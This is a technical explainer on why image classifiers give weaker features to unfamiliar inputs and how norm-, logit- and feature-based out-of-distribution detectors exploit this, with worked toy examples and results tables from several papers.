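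In a single linear layer, where **z** is a weight matrix times the pixels, Θ reduces to the dot product **x** · **x**ₘ. If an image has a large dot product with many dog photographs, training moves its **z** in the same direction as theirs, while the **z** of an image perpendicular to every training image doesn't change. In a deep network, Θ depends on the architecture and changes during training. It becomes constant only in the limit of infinitely wide layers, where theorists call it the neural tangent kernel. Huang and colleagues suggest that Θ may fall off with distance from the training data, as common similarity measures do, but they don't prove this for the networks they use.

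Where features lie before training also matters. Huang and colleagues found that in networks with random weights, the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images lie near one point, which they call the feature space singularity. They show this for a LeNet with digits and clothing, and for a 34-layer ResNet with CIFAR-10 and house numbers. When they trained the LeNet on digits, the digit features moved faster and left this point, while the clothing features stayed close to it.

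The equation is exact for gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The claim that unfamiliar images have a small Θ is empirical, and the measured speeds support it for this pair of datasets. The claim covers only inputs of bounded size, which excludes the images scaled up without limit in the theorem of Hein and colleagues.

The analysis predicts a small distance from the starting point, which implies a small magnitude only if the starting point is near zero. If the starting point has length 3, a **z** that never moves keeps that length, and the **z** of a known image could move some distance and end up shorter.

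### Distance from the gathering point as a score

Huang and colleagues turn the distance into a detector. They feed uniform random noise to the trained network, on the grounds that noise is as far from the training distribution as an image can be, and take the average of its features as an estimate **z**\* of the gathering point. The score is

$$\text{distance score}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{z}(\mathbf{x}) - \mathbf{z}^{*}\|$$

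For each layer, the full method changes the test image slightly in the direction that increases such a distance, then computes the distance. It then takes a weighted sum of the distances across layers. The table compares the method's AUROC with that of the maximum softmax probability.

| Known images | OOD images | Maximum softmax probability | Distance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | Digits (MNIST) | 77.3% | 99.6% |
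| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 89.9% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet dogs | Other ImageNet images | 88.5% | 93.1% |
| Sharp photographs of celebrities | Blurry photographs of celebrities | 71.7% | 78.3% |
| Web photographs of celebrities | Faces from video | 60.0% | 86.7% |

These results are less direct evidence for the gathering effect than they appear. Huang and colleagues tuned the layer weights and the size of the image change on 1,000 known and 1,000 OOD images from each pair being tested, whereas the maximum softmax probability needs no such tuning. Lee and Kang warn that a detector tuned this way may learn to recognise a particular dataset.

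CIFAR-10 and house numbers have different distances at every layer, while ImageNet dogs and the other ImageNet images have similar distances in the early layers and separate only later. Huang and colleagues attribute the early similarity to the images' shared source, which gives them similar low-level statistics. The later layers therefore provide most of the separation when only the object is new.

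### A classifier hidden in each layer

Park and colleagues' explanation doesn't depend on whether lengths grow or shrink. They measure the size of a layer's activations by the L1 norm, which is the sum of their absolute values, instead of the Euclidean length. They argue that this norm equals the largest logit of a second classifier hidden in the layer.

A fully connected ReLU network without biases is piecewise linear, so for a given image, the layers above any hidden layer act as a single matrix **C**. The logits are **C** times **a**, where **a** is the vector of that hidden layer's activations. **C** can change from image to image because different ReLUs switch off. It is fixed only at the last hidden layer, where it is the matrix of class weights.

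Replacing every positive entry of **C** with 1 and every other entry with −1 gives the hidden classifier. Its logit for a class is the sum of the activations that count towards the class minus the sum of those that count against it. Because every weight is 1 or −1, the logit cannot exceed the L1 norm of the activations, and it equals that norm when every active unit counts towards the class.

For example, suppose that of the four activations in the invented dog, cat and truck network, muzzle and fur count towards dog, ears and fur towards cat, and only wheels towards truck. For each class, the remaining activations count against it.

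| Image | Muzzle, ears, fur, wheels | L1 norm | Hidden logits for dog, cat, truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4, 0, 3, 0 | 7 | 7, −1, −7 |
| Cat | 0, 4, 3, 0 | 7 | −1, 7, −7 |
| Truck | 0, 0, 0, 5 | 5 | −5, −5, 5 |
| Horse | 1, 0, 3, 0 | 4 | 4, 2, −4 |
| Horse pulling a cart | 0, 0, 4, 3 | 7 | 1, 1, −1 |

For the three known images, the L1 norm equals the largest hidden logit. The horse is lower on both measures. The horse with the cart has the same L1 norm as the dog, but its largest hidden logit is only 1, because fur and wheels never count towards the same class.

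The equality is a theorem, but it has a strong condition. Training must align the signs so well that the active units of a known image are exactly those with positive weights for its class. When the alignment is imperfect, Park and colleagues prove that the gap between the norm and the logit for class k is at most

$$\|\mathbf{a}\|_{\infty} \, \|\operatorname{sign}(\mathbf{a}) - \mathbf{b}_k\|_1$$

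where **b**ₖ is the row of 1s and −1s for class k, ‖**a**‖∞ is the largest activation, and an inactive unit has sign −1. For the horse with the cart and the dog class, this gives 16, while the actual gap is 6.

To test the condition, they trained a network with five fully connected hidden layers on CIFAR-10. The hidden classifiers became more accurate and more confident during training, and the signs aligned better as the gap shrank. So the argument holds as a tendency in real networks, even if the exact equality needs ideal conditions.

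The same result doesn't establish that OOD images have smaller norms unless the largest hidden logit of the OOD image is lower than that of every in-distribution image by enough to cover the gap. Park and colleagues support this premise with earlier theory on classifier confidence, which has conditions of its own. Their proof thus reduces the question of why the norm is low to why the hidden confidence is low.

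Park and colleagues also take a smaller step, from the L1 norm to the Euclidean length, using a standard inequality. With 512 activations, the inequality allows the L1 norm to be anywhere from 1 to about 22.6 times the Euclidean length, so it doesn't guarantee that the two measures rank images in the same order, though they will often agree.

### Why class labels aren't needed

The construction does not require the classes to be meaningful. Park and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under five labelling schemes and using the L1 norm to detect images from six other datasets.

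| Labels | Norm separates OOD from training images | Separation carries over to new in-distribution images |
|---|---|---|
| The usual ten classes | Yes | Yes |
| A separate class for each image, with altered copies | Yes | Yes |
| A separate class for each image, without copies | Yes | No |
| Two classes at random | Yes | No |
| One class for everything | No | Nothing to carry over |

If every image has the same label, the network can lower its loss by giving every image the same response, without extracting features. Any labels that force it to tell images apart, even random labels, produce a larger norm for the training images. But a network can fit random labels by memorising individual images, and new images share little of what it memorised. The norm is also larger for new images only if the images within a class have something in common. Altered copies of a single image are enough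 to form such a class, which is why the effect also appears in self-supervised networks, which train without human labels.

Park and colleagues also measured how evenly each unit splits between active and inactive over the in-distribution images. In every scheme that required telling images apart, a more even split went with better detection. The split evened out more during training in the deeper layers, and detection was also better there.

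### How the signal shrinks with depth

Kang and colleagues attribute the difference in magnitude mainly to depth. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, and a trained weight matrix typically amplifies a few directions and nearly removes the rest. An input outside those few directions produces a small output, even if the input itself is large.

Suppose the next layer responds only to the direction (0.8, 0.6). An input of (4, 3) has length 5 and lies exactly along this direction, so the layer keeps all of it. An input of (0, 5) also has length 5, but the layer keeps only a length of 3, or 36% of the squared length. If the layer after it also keeps 36%, only 13% of the original squared length is left. A modest mismatch in direction can therefore become a large difference in magnitude after several layers.

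Kang and colleagues found smaller activations for rotated and noisy images in a four-layer network trained on MNIST and a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. For each layer, they divided the average squared size of the output by the average for normal images. In the later layers, this ratio fell consistently as the rotation or noise increased, and it fell further with each layer. The share of the features' squared length that lay within the main directions of a later weight matrix also fell.

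A 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet showed the same trends on sketches and artistic renditions of the known classes. In these measurements, overlap and magnitude fell together. Kang and colleagues didn't vary overlap on its own, so the claim that lower overlap causes lower magnitude rests on the matrix argument.

Normalization might be expected to remove the effect. Layer normalization rescales the features of each image to a standard size, and batch normalization rescales each feature using averages from the training data. But networks trained with either kind, or with none, gave similar results on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. A likely reason is that normalization changes the size of the features without turning them towards the directions that the next matrix reads. (Batch normalization can also cause isolated high activations, which a later section covers.)

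### What remains when the signal is gone

As the signal from the image shrinks, the biases, which are the same for every image, make up more of the output. Kang and colleagues set the signal in a late layer to zero and let only the biases pass through the rest of the network. The output was close to the constant prediction that gives the lowest average training loss. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, this prediction is the share of each class in the training data, so a training set of 50% dogs, 30% cats and 20% trucks gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

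When classes are equally common, the best constant prediction gives every class the same probability, as zero logits also would. Experiments on such a classifier can't show whether its output approaches the best constant or just shrinks. Kang and colleagues therefore trained another CIFAR-10 network to predict rewards, with 1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. The best constant prediction is −3.5 for each of the ten classes and 0 for declining. As they added noise to pictures of cars, the predictions moved towards these values, and declining increasingly became the highest-scoring option. In networks that predict a number together with its uncertainty, the predicted uncertainty increased with the distribution shift. Shrinking outputs alone would not explain either result.

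They then tested the idea on eight datasets, including household objects, skin lesions, faces and product reviews, with three kinds of loss. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The easier the two were to distinguish, the closer the original model's predictions were to the best constant. The model for the reviews was DistilBERT, a transformer language model, so the trend isn't limited to convolutional networks. But for the reviews, Kang and colleagues kept only the OOD examples that the model got wrong. Models tend to be less confident about their errors even on familiar data, so this choice may account for part of the trend in the reviews.

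Nearly all of these tests keep the known classes and change the style, quality or source of the images. The closest to tests of novel classes are two datasets whose test images belong to new subtypes of the known classes. The measurements therefore support the mechanism more directly for corrupted and restyled images than for novel classes, such as a horse shown to a network trained only on dogs, cats and trucks.

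### What the theorem covers

Kang and colleagues also prove results for a simplified network, a fully connected ReLU network without biases that sorts inputs of length at most 1 into two classes. It is trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

The network must fit every training example with an output of at least γ in the correct direction. If the layers above a given layer can multiply the length of its activations by at most C₀, those activations must have a length of at least γ/C₀ for each training example. With enough training data, roughly the same bound holds on average for new inputs from the same distribution.

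For OOD inputs, they rely on earlier work showing that gradient flow favours networks with small weights. In networks deeper and wider than the task requires, this pushes each weight matrix towards reading a single direction. Let ε be the average size of the OOD features along that direction at some layer, L the number of layers and C₂ a constant. The theorem then states that the average size of the output is at most, up to a constant factor,

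$$C_0 \left( \epsilon + C_2^{-1/L} \sqrt{\frac{L+1}{L}} \right)$$

The inequality as printed doesn't establish Kang and colleagues' interpretation, which is that the output collapses when OOD features don't align with the direction, and that the collapse worsens with depth. For a fixed C₂, the second term approaches 1 as L grows. Even with ε at zero, the bound then approaches C₀, which is already the largest output that any allowed input could produce. The idea may well be sound, because an earlier step of the proof contains a tighter expression that does approach zero.

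The theorem does not address whether OOD features miss the direction. Kang and colleagues hypothesise that they do, because training never optimises the network for such inputs.

A separate result covers a network whose only bias is added at the end. Training makes this bias proportional to the sum of the labels (1 or −1) of the training examples closest to the decision boundary, so it points towards the best constant prediction only if the classes are about as common among these examples as in the whole training set. Real networks have biases in many layers, and for these networks the evidence comes from the measurement with the signal set to zero.

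### Inputs that strengthen the signal

The mechanism depends on unfamiliar inputs aligning poorly with the weights, but an attacker can search for inputs that align well. Kang and colleagues altered MNIST digits with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss. The altered digits produced larger features than the originals at every layer, and predictions further from the best constant. They suggest that the attack aligns the features with the weights. This could also explain why the altered noise images of Hein and colleagues produced high confidence.

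Ordinary corruption can also make features larger. In a network that estimates age from photographs of faces, blurring the images made the features in one layer smaller, as expected. Impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over the image, made them larger and moved the predictions away from the best constant prediction. Kang and colleagues aren't sure why, but they suspect that the network uses uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles, which is consistent with its age estimates rising as they added more noise.

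## Which features respond less to novel objects

The length of **z** can fall because every feature responds a little more weakly, or because some features hardly respond while the rest stay the same. Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argue in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that the features that respond less are those the network learned for the known classes. On their account, logit-based detectors work because a novel object lacks familiar features, and the score does not reflect what is new about the object. For example, a horse gets a low dog logit because it lacks a dog's muzzle. Its hooves and mane do not affect the logit because training gave the network no reason to detect them.

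The hypothesis has awkward consequences for such detectors. They should reject a dog that stands mostly behind a fence, because the fence hides familiar features. They should also accept a photograph of a dog next to a horse, because the dog supplies those features. (A later section covers images with two objects.)

### Ten active features against six

On CIFAR-10, Dietterich and Guyer counted how many final-layer activations were above 1. Images of known classes had about 10 on average, and images of novel classes about 6.

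The count fits the hypothesis, but it would also fit all features weakening by the same factor. If an image has activations of 4, 3, 1.5 and 1.2, halving them all reduces the number above 1 from four to two without changing their relative sizes. To find out which features respond less, we have to examine each feature's activation and its effect on the logit.

### How a feature can lower a logit

Feature j adds its activation times its class weight, wⱼₖzⱼ, to the logit of class k. Take a novel image that the network assigns to class k, and compare it with the average known image of that class (written with a bar). Leaving out the bias, its logit is lower by

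$$\bar{\ell}_k - \ell_k = \sum_j w_{jk} \left( \bar{z}_j - z_j \right)$$

A feature with a positive weight lowers the logit when it responds less than usual, because evidence for the class is missing. A feature with a negative weight lowers it when it responds more than usual, which adds evidence against the class.

The invented network that classifies dogs, cats and trucks can illustrate both. Suppose the dog class has weights of 1 for muzzle, −0.5 for pointed ears, 0.5 for fur and −0.5 for wheels. The table lists the products of these weights and the activations given earlier.

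| Image | Muzzle | Pointed ears | Fur | Wheels | Dog logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Horse | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Horse pulling a cart | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

The horse's total is 3 lower than the dog's, entirely because of the muzzle. The total for the horse with the cart is 5 lower than the dog's. The missing muzzle lowers it by 4 and the wheels by another 1.5, while the stronger fur response raises it by 0.5.

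This analysis depends on the signs of the weights, which the softmax alone doesn't determine, because adding the same number to a feature's weight in every class shifts all the logits equally without changing the probabilities. Dietterich and Guyer started training from small weights and used weight decay, and each feature's weights then summed to almost exactly zero over the classes. The loss gradient on these weights always sums to zero, so only weight decay changes their sum. A negative weight therefore means that the feature lowers that class's logit relative to the others.

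### Blurring the object

A feature may respond to the object itself or to its surroundings. To tell which, Dietterich and Guyer used PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, and treated eight classes as known and seven as novel. They blurred the main object in each photograph and compared the activations before and after. They used the change to give each feature an on-object score, which is positive if the feature responds to the object and negative if it responds more once the object is blurred.

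Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, describe how a network can build a feature that responds more strongly when an object is hidden. A unit with a negative connection to a snout detector and a positive input from somewhere else stays active until a snout appears. They call this an encoded absence and report that it is common in image classifiers. For example, a network can use the absence of another breed's snout as evidence for an Irish setter. But a feature that responds to smooth surfaces would also respond more to a blurred patch, so a negative on-object score doesn't always indicate an encoded absence.

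The signs of the on-object score and the class weight together give four types of feature.

| Effect of the visible object on the feature | Class weight | The logit falls if the feature is |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthens it | Positive | Weaker than usual |
| Strengthens it | Negative | Stronger than usual |
| Weakens it | Positive | Weaker than usual |
| Weakens it | Negative | Stronger than usual |

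The hypothesis is mainly about the first row, which Dietterich and Guyer call positive presence. In their detailed example, novel image 838, positive presence features lower the largest logit by 6.232. The other three types lower it by 1.114, 0.050 and 0.130, so positive presence accounts for 83% of the total reduction.

Image 838 is an extreme case that they picked to illustrate the method, so it can't show how large the effect usually is. They therefore repeated the split for all 857 novel images, and found that detection was more accurate when the positive presence effect was larger. They conclude that better detection requires more features that respond specifically to known objects and stay inactive for novel ones.

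Some of this agreement is automatic, because the positive presence effect is part of the drop in the score. Choosing the class with the largest logit also favours the hypothesis. If an image strongly activates features that lower the dog logit, the network will probably assign it to another class, so evidence against the winning class tends to be small whatever the image shows.

Dietterich and Guyer acknowledge that blurring an object leaves its outline visible. If a feature responds to a dog's silhouette, blurring the dog may hardly change the feature's activation, and the on-object score will then understate how much the feature depends on the dog.

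### Maximum logit against Mahalanobis distance

Dietterich and Guyer derived three predictions from the hypothesis. The first is that the maximum logit should detect novel objects better than the Mahalanobis distance if missing class features reveal those objects. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far **z** lies from the nearest class average, weighting the features the same way for every class. The maximum logit weights the features separately for each class and mostly ignores those that are irrelevant to that class.

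The table gives the AUROC for both, for the maximum softmax probability, and for DICE, a method by Sun and Li. All the novel images come from the same dataset as the known ones, except in the ImageNet rows, which use two sets of novel classes chosen by Vaze and colleagues, one easy and one hard. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The first three rows are averages over five random splits of the classes.

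| Dataset | Known / novel classes | Network | Maximum logit | Maximum softmax probability | DICE | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 / 4 | DenseNet-100 | 88.3% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 / 10 | DenseNet-100 | 75.7% | 72.6% | 73.8% | 54.0% |
| ImageNette | 6 / 4 | ResNet-34 | 81.4% | 78.4% | 77.1% | 45.4% |
| ImageNet, easy | 1,000 / 1,000 | ResNet-34 | 81.8% | 78.5% | 81.5% | 63.5% |
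| ImageNet, hard | 1,000 / 1,000 | ResNet-34 | 73.2% | 71.8% | 73.3% | 51.5% |

The prediction holds in every row, and by a wide margin. On ImageNette the Mahalanobis distance does worse than chance.

The DICE column bears on the hypothesis too. DICE keeps only the 10% of class weights that make the largest positive contributions on average and sets the rest to zero, including every negative weight. It then computes the energy score. Its AUROC is within two points of the maximum logit's everywhere except on ImageNette, where it is 4.3 points lower. So most of the signal survives without any evidence against a class, which is what the hypothesis would lead one to expect. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because DICE also replaces the maximum logit with the energy.)

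However, the gap between maximum logit and Mahalanobis distance varies a lot. Dietterich and Guyer found a gap of nearly 29 points. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a ResNet-18 trained on all of CIFAR-10 and tested on near OOD images from other datasets scores 87.5% with the maximum logit and 84.2% with the Mahalanobis distance, a gap of about 3 points. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the near OOD figures are 76.5% and 55.4%, a gap of about 21 points.

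The order can even reverse in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine them by attention instead of convolution. In *Sparsity as a Key*, Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) report that for one of these networks, ViT-B/16, with ImageNet as the known data, the Mahalanobis distance reaches 79.0% on near OOD images and the maximum logit 68.3%. When they fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis distance was slightly ahead for near OOD images but well behind for house numbers, at 78.1% against 89.5%. The first prediction holds for the networks and novel classes that Dietterich and Guyer tested, but these results show that it can't be a general law about familiar features.

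### Blurred objects look novel

The second prediction is that hiding a known object should make it look novel. Dietterich and Guyer treated blurring the PASCAL photographs as an extreme form of occlusion. When both known and novel objects were sharp, the maximum logit separated them with an AUROC of 67.1% (95% confidence interval 64.2% to 70.0%). When only the known objects were blurred, the AUROC fell to 54.0% (50.9% to 57.1%), barely above chance.

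A detector that flags novel objects by their low logits will raise many false alarms for known objects that are hard to see in the image.

Blurring is a weaker test of the hypothesis because a blurred patch in a sharp photograph is itself unusual, so a detector that responded to novelty might reject it as well. Real occlusion by a fence removes more than blurring does, since it hides part of the dog completely, including the outline, but it also adds a new object, which may activate features of its own. The experiment would separate the two explanations better if it removed familiar features without adding anything unfamiliar, but that is hard to do to a photograph.

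### Training on extra classes

The third prediction is that training on additional classes will improve detection, even if those classes are of no interest themselves, because the network will learn more informative features. Dietterich and Guyer chose 10 classes of CIFAR-100 as known and 10 as novel. They trained one DenseNet on the 10 known classes and another on those 10 plus the remaining 80. For detection, they used each network's largest logit among the 10 known classes and ignored the second network's other 80 logits.

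The extra classes raised the AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%, with standard deviations of 3.3 and 3.6 points over five repetitions. They also changed how specialised the 384 features were. To measure this, Dietterich and Guyer called a feature active on an image if its activation exceeded the 60th percentile of all activations for known images. In the ordinary network, most features were active on 30% to 50% of the known images, and none on less than 20%. The spread was much wider with the extra classes. Five features were active on at most 2% of the images, which suggests they had become specialised, while 20 were active on at least 70%. It is unclear what the classifier does with this second group.

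The average activation on known images also rose, from 0.34 to 0.51. Dietterich and Guyer think the loss causes this, since the correct logit must be higher to outweigh 89 others than to outweigh nine.

Novel images activated fewer features than known images at the thresholds tested, even in a network trained on 90 kinds of object, which might be expected to respond more fully to novel ones. The features' contributions to the logit of the predicted class were also smaller for novel images, even when measured by size regardless of sign. This last result favours the hypothesis, because strong evidence against the class would have produced large negative contributions.

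The improvement in AUROC has other possible causes. The second network saw about nine times as many training images, so it may have learned better features from the extra data. The extra classes may also resemble the novel ones. CIFAR-100 consists of 20 groups of five related classes, so a novel class chosen at random will usually have relatives among the 80. If the novel class is wolf and the extra classes include fox, the network may learn features that respond to both animals and lower the scores for the 10 known classes. The wolf's low score would then come partly from features it activates.

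In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that resemblance matters in a related experiment. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with a third "other" class containing cups and skyscrapers. The third class worked for detecting bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Their network used the extra class directly as a detector, unlike Dietterich and Guyer's, so the result may not apply to Dietterich and Guyer's network. An experiment that kept the amount of training data fixed and varied how closely the extra classes resembled the novel ones would help to separate the effect of resemblance from that of the amount of data.

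### Core features of the predicted class

Dietterich and Guyer treat each final-layer activation as one feature, although a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Oh and colleagues try to separate these responses with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. They trained it on ImageNet training images, using the 768 numbers from which ViT-B/16 makes its prediction. The autoencoder has 7,680 features and keeps only the 128 strongest active for each image.

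The researchers defined the core features of each ImageNet class as those with the highest average activation for that class. Classes share almost no core features unless they are closely related, such as similar breeds of animal. The researchers then gave the network OOD images and compared three averages: how strongly true members of a class activate its core features, how strongly OOD images assigned to that class activate them, and how strongly OOD images activate the core features of other classes.

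The OOD images activated the core features of their predicted class clearly, but more weakly than true members of that class. They hardly activated the core features of other classes. For instance, plant photographs that the network labelled as plant pots activated the plant pot features and left the rosehip features near zero. The activation was also less concentrated and peaked lower on the features that matter most for the class. Oh et al. saw the same pattern on several OOD datasets.

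This result is close to what the familiarity hypothesis predicts, and it adds detail about which features weaken. Part of it was to be expected, because the network assigned the image to the class it resembled, so the image was bound to activate that class's features more than a random class's. The gap between OOD images and true members of the class is more informative.

Their detector rescales the core activations to sum to one, which removes their overall strength, and measures how far the resulting proportions depart from the class average. Its AUROC is 79.0% for near and 92.8% for far OOD images, compared with 68.3% and 83.5% for the maximum logit in the same network. So in this transformer, the familiar features change in their proportions as well as in their overall strength. Oh and colleagues didn't test a convolutional network or examine what individual features respond to.

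The method can't show whether novel objects also produce features of their own. The autoencoder learned its features only from ImageNet training images, so it can represent a hoof only as a mixture of features for other things. It must also use 128 features for every image. If the core features of the predicted class weaken, others replace them, so the flatter response is partly a result of the autoencoder's design.

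### Absence of the familiar, presence of the novel

The same difficulty affects every network trained only on known classes. If training never required a network to detect hooves, none of its features can indicate that a hoof is present. Dietterich and Guyer compare this to a 1970 experiment in which kittens grew up seeing only vertical or only horizontal lines. The cats were later almost blind to lines in the other direction, and ignored a rod held that way.

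Taken strictly, the hypothesis is nearly true by definition. Experiments can test it if "presence of the novel" means that a novel object activates learned features too strongly or in unusual combinations, as with the wheels behind the horse. The claim is then that these activations matter less than the missing features. The split into four types suggests that this is true for the winning logit. But many features have little weight in that logit, so it would not reveal excess activation in them.

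In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) base their objection to the familiarity hypothesis on this point. For each class, the network gives small weights to features that are important for other classes. These weights help distinguish the known classes, but they also suppress unexpected activations that could reveal a novel object. Rabinowitz and colleagues call this the attenuation hypothesis. In one example, they compared known images of an ImageNet class with novel images that the network confidently assigned to it. The average logits were close, at 8.96 and 8.14, although the features before weighting were visibly different.

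The COSTARR detector compares an image's features with the average for its predicted class, both before and after multiplying by the class weights. It then multiplies the similarity by the rescaled maximum logit. The table shows results from testing these parts separately, with ImageNet as the known data and NINCO, a set of photographs checked for hidden ImageNet objects, as the novel data. The measure is an area between 0 and 1, related to AUROC, in which a known image counts as a success only if the network also classifies it correctly.

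| Score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXtV2-H | Hiera-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.625 | 0.735 | 0.706 |
| Similarity of weighted features | 0.365 | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Similarity of unweighted features | 0.681 | 0.773 | 0.809 |
| Similarity of both | 0.690 | 0.775 | 0.809 |
| COSTARR | 0.699 | 0.782 | 0.812 |

COSTARR scores highest in all three networks, the first two convolutional and the third a transformer. In ResNet-50, the unweighted features do far better than the weighted ones. However, the three similarity scores also determine the predicted class, so the very low 0.365 may reflect poor classification more than poor detection. In the other two networks the difference is at most 0.002, so the suppressed activations seem to add little there.

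A better result with unweighted features also doesn't prove that novel content caused the improvement. In the invented network, the horse had a cosine of 0.82 with the dog. An image with all of the dog's features plus wheels, (4, 0, 3, 4), has a cosine of 0.78. Similarity falls whether a feature is missing, as in the horse, or added, as with the wheels. A detector would have to score shortfalls and excesses separately to distinguish the two cases, and COSTARR doesn't do this.

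Li and colleagues asked how much information about novelty the final layer contains. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both known and OOD images, whereas an ordinary detector is trained without OOD images. Even this classifier couldn't fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images of other classes. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is too strong because a non-linear classifier might do better. But the error does suggest that the features of some novel objects contain little sign of their novelty.

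In a smaller example, they trained a ResNet-18 on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 and tested it on dogs. The features of cats and dogs overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 53.7%. The network only had to tell cats from vehicles, and whatever features it used for that are also present in dogs. No feature responds to what distinguishes dogs from cats.

For other images, **z** can contain signs of a novel object, but they are hard to use because their directions depend on the object. Li and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis distance to a limited number of directions, chosen with the help of the OOD images, and its AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But in a small vision transformer, the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. A missing feature of a known class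 is easier to look for, because the features to expect are known in advance from the training data.

Dietterich and Guyer suggest a way to use that advantage and still detect that something new is present. A separate detector would find regions with interesting content of any kind, and the classifier would then check whether each region activates the expected number of features. A region that clearly contains something but activates few features would be a candidate for a novel object. They leave this as a proposal. They also expect adversarial changes to raise the logit of one familiar class more easily than they can lower the logits of all familiar classes. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) examines this prediction.

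## Detectors that measure magnitude

The simplest detector based on weak activations computes the length of **z** and rejects an image if the result is too small:

$$\|\mathbf{z}\| = \sqrt{\sum_j z_j^2}$$

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, observed that the length of a network's feature vector is often lower for unknown characters than for the digits the network has learned to classify. An engineer can set a threshold without OOD images by computing the length for known images held out from training and picking the value that 95% of them reach.

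The formula doesn't include the class weights, so the norm doesn't measure whether a long **z** fits any class. For example, suppose that in the invented dog, cat and truck network, each class weight vector has length 1 and points in the same direction as the **z** of its class.

| Image | Length of **z** | Largest logit |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 5 | 5 |
| Cat | 5 | 5 |
| Truck | 5 | 5 |
| Horse | 3.2 | 2.6 |
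| Horse pulling a cart | 5 | 3 |

With a threshold of 4, the norm rejects the horse but accepts the horse with the cart. The maximum logit rejects both, because it multiplies the norm by a cosine, and the horse with the cart has a cosine of at most 0.6 with any class.

Because the norm ignores the classes, it also works in networks that have no class weights, as one would expect if the norm is the confidence of a hidden classifier.

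The bare norm's performance depends heavily on the network. Vaze and colleagues found that it works very well in their small network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes. Park and colleagues tested the L1 version, the sum of the activations, and got an average AUROC of 92.4% with CIFAR-10 as the known data. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, they got 58.0%, which is close to chance.

### Why the maximum logit keeps the magnitude

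In the earlier example, the three weight vectors have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart. If **z** points along one of them, doubling the length of **z** from 3 to 6 raises the maximum logit from 3 to 6 and the energy from 3.02 to 6.00. The log of the maximum softmax probability is the maximum logit minus the energy, so it rises by only 0.02.

Even that small a difference would rank the two images if nothing else varied, but direction also varies, and its effect easily outweighs what remains of the effect of length. For example, a known image might have a **z** of length 6 that points 45 degrees away from its class, towards a second class, while a novel image has a **z** of length 3 that points straight at a class.

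| Image | Length of **z** | Maximum logit | Energy | Maximum softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, 45 degrees off | 6 | 4.24 | 4.31 | 0.936 |
| Novel, straight at a class | 3 | 3.00 | 3.02 | 0.978 |

The novel image has the higher softmax score, but the known image scores higher on the other measures. Energy and maximum logit usually rank images the same way, because the energy exceeds the maximum logit by at most log K, where K is the number of classes.

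### Better classifiers make better detectors

Vaze and colleagues used the maximum logit to question whether detecting novel classes requires elaborate methods. Many papers compared their methods with the maximum softmax probability of an ordinary classifier, but the figures for that baseline came from networks trained for only 30 epochs (passes through the training data). Vaze and colleagues trained the same kind of network for 600 epochs, with a better learning-rate schedule and stronger random alterations of the training images, and then replaced the softmax probability with the maximum logit. The table gives the AUROC at each stage, averaged over five splits of the classes.

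| Known and novel classes | Published baseline | Better training | Better training and maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 6 and 4 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| House numbers, 6 and 4 | 88.6% | 96.0% | 97.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 6 and 4 | 67.7% | 90.1% | 93.6% |
| 4 from CIFAR-10, 10 from CIFAR-100 | 81.6% | 95.6% | 97.9% |
| 4 from CIFAR-10, 50 from CIFAR-100 | 80.5% | 94.0% | 96.5% |
| TinyImageNet, 20 and 180 | 57.7% | 82.7% | 83.0% |

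The average gain is 15.6 points. Improved training accounts for about 13.9 points and the change of score for the other 1.7. The strongest competing method, ARPL + CS, trains against generated images that stand in for unknown classes. When Vaze and colleagues gave it the same improved training, its average was within 0.03 points of the maximum logit's.

They attribute the gain from training to a link between accuracy and detection. Across three methods and the standard small datasets, accuracy on the known classes correlated with AUROC on the novel ones at 0.95. Among different kinds of network trained on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 for novel classes that resemble the known ones and 0.63 for those that don't. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99 for both kinds of novel class.

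One argument for the link comes from calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, among all predictions made with 70% confidence, 70% are correct, and likewise for every other confidence level. With unlimited data, minimizing the cross-entropy loss gives a calibrated classifier, so a network that generalizes better should also be better calibrated. But calibration covers only known classes, so the argument also relies on a conjecture by Vaze and colleagues that a network responds to novel images as it does to hard training images. If the conjecture holds, Vaze and colleagues expect a stronger classifier to widen the gap in length as well.

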